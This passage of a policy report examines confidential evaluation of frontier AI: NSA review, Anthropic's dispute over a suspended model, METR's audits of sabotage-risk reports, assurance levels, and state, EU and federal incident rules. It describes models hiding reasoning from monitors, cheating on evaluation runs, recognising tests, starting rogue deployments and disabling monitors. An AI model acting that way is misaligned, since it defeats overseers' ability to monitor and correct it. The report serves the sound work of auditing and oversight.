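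If NSA officials find that a model is excellent at breaking into systems, the conflict could lead them to favour a delay so that they can use it before foreign spies do. They might also be lenient with a company whose product they rely on. During testing, the model may discover flaws in widely used software, which the NSA could report to the maintainers or keep for spying. The order creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the repair of software flaws, but section 3 does not require the NSA to tell the clearinghouse about flaws found during a review.

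There is still a reasonable case for using the NSA. Its experts have seen real attacks, so they know which steps are hard. The agency also has to protect government networks, so it has a reason to get flaws fixed. The order also requires limits on how the government may use a submitted model. If those limits forbid intelligence operations during the review, much of the concern disappears. The limits are in the unpublished framework, and the White House could release that passage without helping an attacker.

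The government can also put pressure on developers through procurement, research funding, classified work and export controls, according to Campus Technology. If officials came to expect participation from their suppliers, a company with large federal contracts would have little real choice. The administration has not publicly confirmed that participation is a condition of federal contracts. But when companies discussed safety measures with the White House, some pitched ideas to keep the contracts flowing, according to Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

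A company without federal customers could refuse more easily, although it might lose sales to rivals. Nolan reports that some open-weight developers worry that buyers will prefer "government-approved" models, even though the order provides for no such approval.

### The disputes with Anthropic

Anthropic's disputes with the government in 2026 are the best available test of whether confidential cooperation can survive a serious conflict. One dispute concerned the limits Anthropic places on military use of its models. Reuters reported that in the spring the Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI companies to use their models on classified networks, and left Anthropic out. Even so, parts of the NSA were using Anthropic's Mythos 5 until the White House imposed limits in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

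The dispute over Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic switched off in June, tested the cooperation more directly. The government issued a directive under its export control powers on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary review. The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from access to the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account.

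Anthropic states that the US government, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, and officials provided only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a report that it believes prompted the directive, and concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same ability. It argues that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

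The government's position is harder to judge because its letter did not include its evidence. It may have known who was using the technique, or against which systems, and been unable to write this in an unclassified document. Officials may also have felt they had to act quickly because the models had, according to Anthropic, reached hundreds of millions of people. A request to fix flaws can also be a disguised way of finding them. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake.

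Outsiders can't tell whether the suspension was justified because they haven't seen the evidence. Anthropic has the stronger case on how the government handled the suspension. If officials had secret information, they could have shown it to an Anthropic employee with the right clearance and given the company a day or two to respond, unless an attack was already under way. Anthropic apparently did not get even that much notice, despite weeks of joint testing.

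The government and Anthropic quickly resumed cooperation. Forlini reports that they worked together to strengthen security before the models returned. Anthropic commented on the draft framework within seven weeks of the suspension and attended the August meeting. It has since joined other companies in meeting officials about a later White House accord on AI safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

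This is encouraging, but attending meetings is only weak evidence of trust. A company whose products the government can remove overnight has good reason to attend, whether or not it trusts the officials there. An assessment depends more on whether the company still volunteers bad news. An engineer who finds a narrow jailbreak now has to consider that reporting it might lead to a recall. Outsiders could not easily tell if Anthropic or its competitors had become less open since June.

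The suspension also changed what other developers can expect. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the suspension an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the accord's flexibility but finds that it leaves unclear when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene.

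Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a law that sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law could still protect secrets. It could require officials to give a written finding to a cleared employee of the developer, give the developer a short time to reply, and let someone outside the NSA decide the dispute. In an emergency, the government could suspend the model first and hold the hearing within days. Until Congress passes such a law, a developer that enters the voluntary review should have at least one cleared employee whom officials can call, and should decide in advance who has the authority to switch off a model at short notice.

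## Giving confidential evidence to independent auditors

Developers and governments can examine secret evidence about a model, but each has reasons to keep its conclusions private. An independent auditor can read the developer's evidence in confidence and then tell the public whether it supports the developer's claims. The non-profit METR has published several reviews of this kind since 2025. Most concern the risk that a model acts against its developer, so they include little direct discussion of weapons.

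### What an auditor needs and may be refused

An auditor who sees only the published risk report can check its logic but can't tell what the developer left out. With the unredacted report, the auditor can see whether the developer removed weak points along with the secrets. With the test logs, which record what testers asked and what the model did, the auditor can see whether a score reflects the model's ability or a faulty test.

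METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes faults that Anthropic privately disclosed in its own experiments. The experiments tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. Anthropic told METR that they had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

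The auditor also needs access to the developer's internal models, including versions without safeguards, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Staff interviews show whether people work as the documents describe. Finally, the auditor needs the right to publish an opinion that the developer dislikes.

A developer may refuse any of these, sometimes for good reasons. Brundage and colleagues point out that privacy law limits access to some data and export controls may keep foreign nationals from seeing certain information. They want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses without adequate justification. If a developer claimed that a classifier screened all its traffic but wouldn't show the logs, the auditor would count the refusal against the claim, because leaving the claim out of the opinion would reward the developer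 for refusing.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much to trust an auditor's opinion depends on what the auditor saw and for how long. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety classifiers on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the company's documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
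| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs; safety documents; records of computing use; interviews across the company | Whether the company follows its policies in the areas examined; whether it picked out favourable results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; undisclosed training |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of every model; training data; any system, process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception sophisticated enough to corrupt the monitoring |
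| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; inspections at short notice by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon.

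For now, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word, while at AAL-2 they repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model being examined is the one customers use.

An auditor also has to look beyond a company's best-known product. The company may build a version for a government customer with different safeguards, and an auditor who examined only the public version would miss it. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness". The auditor's finding would be correct for the model examined but misleading about the company.

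### Tracing one claim through METR's 2025 review

In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on "sabotage risk". This is the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the data used to train its successor. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that Anthropic also shared a critical review by one of its own teams, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 did not pass an autonomy threshold.

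One of Anthropic's main claims was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Part of the evidence for this was the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If a model plans something harmful, a monitor may be able to read the plan there. But if a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may keep cheating and stop writing about it. METR therefore needed to know how Anthropic had trained the chain of thought.

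METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing out reasoning about deception or other misconduct. Anthropic initially answered that there had been negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

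METR took account of this in its published opinion. It listed as a "significant issue" that Opus 4 might hide bad goals without putting them into words, especially after such training. It "mostly" agreed with Anthropic's claim about hidden reasoning, and still agreed that the overall risk was very low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

METR's question led to a correction, but Anthropic did the checking. If the company had repeated its first answer, METR might not have found the mistake. METR tried to guard against this by asking to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The review therefore had some of the access of an AAL-2 audit, but it relied on the company's word about as much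 as an AAL-1 audit would.

METR also assessed how much Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the company had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redacted passage affected METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions justified, but asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted material on how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models. The public version then disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing used for training. METR could not verify the estimate directly, but readers now know that the argument depends partly on a figure they can't see.

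An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues, though a few of the published ones were new. Someone reading only the final review could easily underestimate how much METR had found wrong.

### The two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

METR published separate reviews of two versions of the report on Claude Opus 4.6: the one it first received and Anthropic's revision. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original.

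Anthropic shared the report on 11 February 2026, and METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. In response to the revision, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones.

One of these issues concerned Anthropic's claim that its training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals. Anthropic had looked mainly at reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR objected that other kinds of training could also produce such goals. In the second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR dropped this objection and went from mostly agreeing with the claim to agreeing with it.

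Anthropic also claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR was "uncertain" about this in both reviews, partly because it expected models to recognise artificial test scenarios. Anthropic could improve an argument within a week, but settling this question would probably require new experiments.

METR also used its own evidence. While measuring the models' abilities, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the earlier Opus 4.5, although it had not tested the two models in the same way.

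METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but a developer can't get it before release. It would also be much weaker for weapons, because an attack may take months to prepare.

Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but METR only had to reword its description of one minor issue, which revealed too much about how Opus 4.6 was trained. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact secrets but not block a review.

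In another review, published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found the evidence inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a small survey about how people used the model and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in a key field.

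METR was right to assess the evidence separately from the conclusion. If it had published only its agreement, Anthropic would have had less reason to collect better evidence for the next model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that its findings do not apply to that next model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already announced in April.

### How METR assessed four companies at once

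Anthropic wrote the argument in each of those reports, and METR reviewed it. METR also carried out its own assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities and about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote a single public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

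METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop. It based this conclusion partly on confidential evidence, but it describes the compromises it made, so readers can judge how much to rely on the conclusion.

Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and withdrew after seeing an unfavourable private report. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that its need for good relations with the companies made it less willing to challenge redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

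These concessions probably made a first attempt possible, since METR couldn't compel companies to take part. They are harder to justify once companies have seen how the process works. An auditor could announce the participants at the start, so that the public would at least know if one withdrew. METR tentatively plans another assessment for late 2026 and wants clearer standards on what companies must disclose.

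### Auditing weapons findings without a clearance

Each of these reviews mostly concerns models acting against their developers. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report explicitly excluded the risk that a model helps novices make biological weapons, so METR's agreement with the report is no evidence of how well Anthropic assessed that risk. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report does cover chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a trust that helps choose Anthropic's board could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

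An auditor without a security clearance could still check much of a weapons assessment. A blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological misuse. An auditor who compared the classifier's logs with the company's policy might have found the gap much sooner, without knowing anything about making weapons.

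But an auditor without a security clearance cannot check a weapons finding that depends on classified facts, such as whether NNSA chose the right nuclear risk indicators.

One remedy is to use auditors with security clearances, who can follow the argument from the classified facts to the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues mention clearances only for AAL-4, where they think government involvement is probably necessary. But cleared specialists are scarce, and officials would have to review anything they published. Like a developer's cleared staff, these auditors would depend on the government whose judgement they were checking.

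Splitting an audit between two teams reduces the number of people who need security clearance. One team examines the company's records, a cleared team examines the classified part of the argument, and a lead auditor combines their findings. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries already divide sensitive audits this way.

The main danger is that the two teams assess different versions of the system. Suppose the cleared team approves a list of 40 indicators in March. In April an engineer removes five that cause too many false alarms. In June the other team confirms that the classifier works as documented. Both teams are right, but the classifier no longer checks for five indicators that the cleared team thought it needed. To prevent this, both teams could sign a short unclassified statement identifying the exact version of the list and of the classifier, and the lead auditor could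 check that the versions match.

The easiest remedy is for the auditor to rely on an agency's conclusion, such as a written statement from NNSA that its indicators cover the main routes to a weapon. This takes little time and reveals few secrets, but nobody independent has checked the statement, and the agency may want to use the model itself. The auditor should present the statement as an assumption, name the agency, and report exactly what question the agency answered.

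Split audits seem the best choice for most weapons findings. Relying on an agency is acceptable temporarily if the auditor clearly discloses it. When a finding would let a developer avoid stronger safeguards, someone with a security clearance who works outside the agency should check it. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposed for the NSA's review could provide such people.

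### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access similar to that of an employee, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can watch a model's development and talk to the people making decisions, instead of testing a finished product for a few weeks.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a model's final version could not have caught problems like the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An outsider can't learn about these procedures by questioning the model. Apollo has an interest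 in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound.

Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access in October. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

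Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs considers METR's six-person team far too small to audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that the team will spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right that six people can't cover the whole company, but they could cover a few important questions well if they chose them themselves and published a list of what they had not examined.

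On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and the research company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Evaluators also need staff who feel free to talk to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious in interviews. A developer could reduce this problem by putting in writing what staff may tell an auditor and letting them speak without a manager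 present.

Embedding does not close the clearance gap, because an ordinary employee can't see classified information either.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical threats and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor will assess the same controls, and an independent board committee will receive reports from both the team and the auditor, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The Accord is voluntary and says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". Some states already have audit laws.

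The companies and the White House agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, CNA (2026) reported. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee review their compliance by then.

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. An auditor could usefully spend that month commenting on drafts. But if contracts fix the auditor's scope before the standards exist, the auditor may later lack the right to see the evidence needed to check whether the companies meet them. The contracts should let the auditor widen the scope once the standards are ready.

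The Accord covers more of the relevant risks than METR's reviews do, because it includes biological and chemical threats. Yet a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that has no security clearances and little experience of testing AI models. None of the commitments that Crowell & Moring lists requires the auditor to publish an opinion. An auditor who reports only to the board can help the company find its mistakes, but gives the public little reason to trust the company.

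### Who pays for and chooses the auditor

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and tokens for running them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report shows that another remains, because an auditor that needs a company's cooperation for its next assessment has a reason to be lenient in the current one.

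Accenture has a more conventional conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture may well meet those criteria, but it still has a valuable business relationship to protect.

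Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. These non-profits could be more independent, though they may struggle to hire enough people. The cost of an audit is small for a frontier developer. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or about $200 million a year, so a $1 million AAL-2 audit would be about 0.5% of either company's yearly investment. The difficulty is paying auditors without letting the company use the money to influence them.

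Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, and that contracts include standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3 and above, they want the funding to come from someone other than the audited company. For example, developers could pay into a common fund run by an independent body that assigns the auditors.

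Until something like this exists, a company's independent board committee could choose the auditor, agree on a fixed term, and have the sole power to end the contract early. Executives who want to release a model then could not dismiss the auditor over an unwelcome finding. The committee would still serve the company, so it should publish its reasons if it ends the contract early.

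## Laws and guidance on confidential reporting to governments

An auditor usually sees confidential evidence only if the developer agrees. Laws in three American states and the European Union now require developers to give governments some of this evidence. Under the state laws, developers keep most of the evidence and give officials summaries, while the EU's regulator expects nearly complete documents. No state law requires developers to report a dangerous finding to the US agencies that know the most about weapons.

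California's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), better known as SB 53, was the first of the three state laws and took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed an amended version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in July 2026.

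All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They put most duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The table compares these laws with the EU's rules and with the voluntary practices that US agencies issued in October 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | October 2026 practices |
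|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Same | Same | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Organisations training or testing highly capable AI agents |
| What | Incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | A report on each model; incidents | Incidents and near misses |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; attorney general for incidents and audits | AI Office | CAISI and the NSA |
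| When | Incidents: 15 days. Summaries: every 3 months or another schedule | Incidents: 72 hours. Summaries: as in California | Incidents: 72 hours. Summaries: as in California. Audit: 30 days after receipt | Model report: by release. Incidents: 2 to 15 days | After any reports the law requires |
| What the public version may omit | Trade secrets; details that threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything the law forbids publishing | Same | Same | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | The organisation decides |
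| Who keeps the full version | Developer, for 5 years | Same | Same, but longer for audit reports | Developer and AI Office | The organisation |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

### What the states require

The state laws cover "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere doesn't count, so a developer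 needs to measure uplift for legal as well as scientific reasons.

A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not fall under this fourth kind.

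The first three kinds require that harm has happened. If foreign spies stole the weights of a very dangerous model, none of the three states would require the developer to report the theft as an incident until somebody was hurt. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer would have five days to report it.

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the developer can't wait until its investigation is finished. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

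Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This is the closest the state laws come to requiring confidential disclosure before anything goes wrong. Summaries are due every three months by default, but in California a developer can set another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, the state's office has to agree to the change. A summary also gives officials little to check. If a company writes that its engineers' use of a model poses a very low biological risk, officials can't tell which tests support this.

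The states exempt incident reports and internal-use assessments from public records laws because, as the California Legislature explains, these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety. California's office must also restrict internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know.

New York's exemption may contain a drafting mistake. It covers internal-use assessments made under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A court would probably disregard the mismatch, though someone seeking the records could try to exploit it.

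State officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, where people with more knowledge of the threat could see them. California and Illinois require officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and national security before doing so. New York leaves this to its office's discretion. Each state will also publish a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents, but the laws cover so few companies that readers may be able to guess which one is involved.

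Developers may redact their published safety frameworks and reports on new models for the reasons in the table. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. None of the three laws gives officials a routine right to read those versions. An attorney general could presumably seek them in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect the redactions were hiding something.

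The penalties are small for large developers, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the sections on civil penalties don't cover them.

### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois also requires large developers to undergo a yearly audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* calls this the first such requirement in any state. New York considered an audit requirement but left it out of the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

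The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on company premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

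Under the text of the act, the company may keep its redactions even in the copy officials request, although National Law Review describes the state as receiving full reports. A private auditor may therefore read material that the attorney general does not see. But the act exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one occasionally.

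The auditor judges only whether the company has substantially complied with the act's requirements, which include following its own framework. If that framework sets the threshold for biological risk too high, the company can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

This also weakens the industry's main objection. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that private firms would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. But checking whether a company ran the tests it promised is much less subjective than deciding whether its model is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and the House passed it 110 to 0.

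The act bars a company from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, provided the payment doesn't depend on the audit's result. It is unclear whether a joint business group, such as the one Accenture has with Anthropic, would count as a financial interest. It would help if the attorney general settled this before 2028, since large consulting firms are likely to want the work.

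LegiScan's *IL SB0315* gives the Illinois act's effective date as 1 January 2027, and the act's section on incidents sets no later date for reporting them. But National Law Review gives 2028 as the start of incident reporting. A cautious developer would be ready to report from January 2027.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and summarise how far they were involved, but it does not require an audit, so the developer can use assessors very little. California's two auditing laws of 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the auditors. AB 1405 began as a bill to make AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 began as a plan for state-recognised private bodies to certify models. A developer relying on either law should check whether an auditor has to give the state its findings, and whether SB 53's public records exemptions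 would cover them.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

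Developers can follow the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice to show that they comply. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it has to show compliance another way. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as cyberattacks and loss of control.

A company that signs agrees to give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model in the EU. The report explains how the company tested the model and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The company may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security laws require it, so it can't withhold information for being embarrassing or a trade secret. The company publishes at most a summary, and only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

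The code also calls for independent external evaluators. A company may skip them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has looked early and properly for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception matters for nuclear and biological risks, where many of the best-qualified people work for governments. A company could honestly report that no suitable evaluator was available, and the AI Office would then have to rely on the company's own tests alone.

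Article 78 of the EU AI Act obliges officials to protect the information they receive, including trade secrets and information that affects public or national security. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary. A developer's information is still only as safe as the AI Office's computers and staff can keep it, and a model report on biological risk would be very useful to an attacker.

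The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A version of a model built only for an intelligence service would fall outside it, but a model on general sale is not exempt just because the NSA also uses it. The act also leaves national security to the member states, so the AI Office has no weapons laboratories or intelligence officers of its own. It may receive more of a developer's evidence than any American regulator does, but be less able to judge whether a threat model is realistic.

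Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information beyond what developers choose to put in their reports, and the Commission can fine a developer for answers that are incorrect, incomplete or misleading. It sent information requests in August 2026, the month its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began. Because officials choose what to ask for, they could request the logs of one biological test, for instance, instead of accepting the company's description of it.

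### The October 2026 incident practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies call AI "super intelligence" or SI, the Trump administration's term. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the wider effort behind the practices, which included a workshop with more than 400 participants.

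The practices introduce the term "SI control incident" for an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become an SI control incident. According to National Law Review, if an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it does not count as an SI control incident.

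The NSA (2026) press release uses a slightly different definition, which refers to actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. If an agent switched off its monitor inside a sealed test environment, its action would probably meet the first definition but perhaps not the press release's. The practices also cover near misses, so an operator should report such a case anyway.

Three of the ten practices deal with reporting. The operator should first tell anyone whose systems the agent compromised, including third parties that were not the final target. The operator should then meet its legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. Finally, it should voluntarily give CAISI and the NSA AI-specific information, namely what the agent did without permission and why. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the operator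 should share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

The operator needs evidence to make such a report, so the practices recommend keeping tamper-resistant logs of the agent's actions and reasoning, and preserving the model's weights and the test environment as far as an investigation requires. Operators should have people verify the key facts and should also check them with models from a different family, presumably because models in the same family may make the same errors.

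These practices apply even when nobody is hurt, so they cover many events that the state laws miss. But they carry no penalties, and recent experience suggests that companies can be slow to report. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, states that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days.

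The author's company sells security, but these delays are a real problem. They show the limits of a 72-hour deadline, which starts only once a developer knows enough about the incident. In the Philadelphia case, better monitoring would have helped more than a stricter deadline.

His main criticism is that the agencies wrote for the companies that run the agents and gave little guidance to the organisations the agents attack. The criticism is fair, although the practice of notifying affected third parties partly addresses it.

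The practices could gain legal force indirectly. National Law Review's summary predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. California's emergency office may also accept federal guidance in place of its own incident rule if the guidance is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to comply through the guidance would then break state law by not following it. The October practices probably don't qualify yet, because they make reporting to CAISI and the NSA voluntary.

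### A hypothetical biological finding

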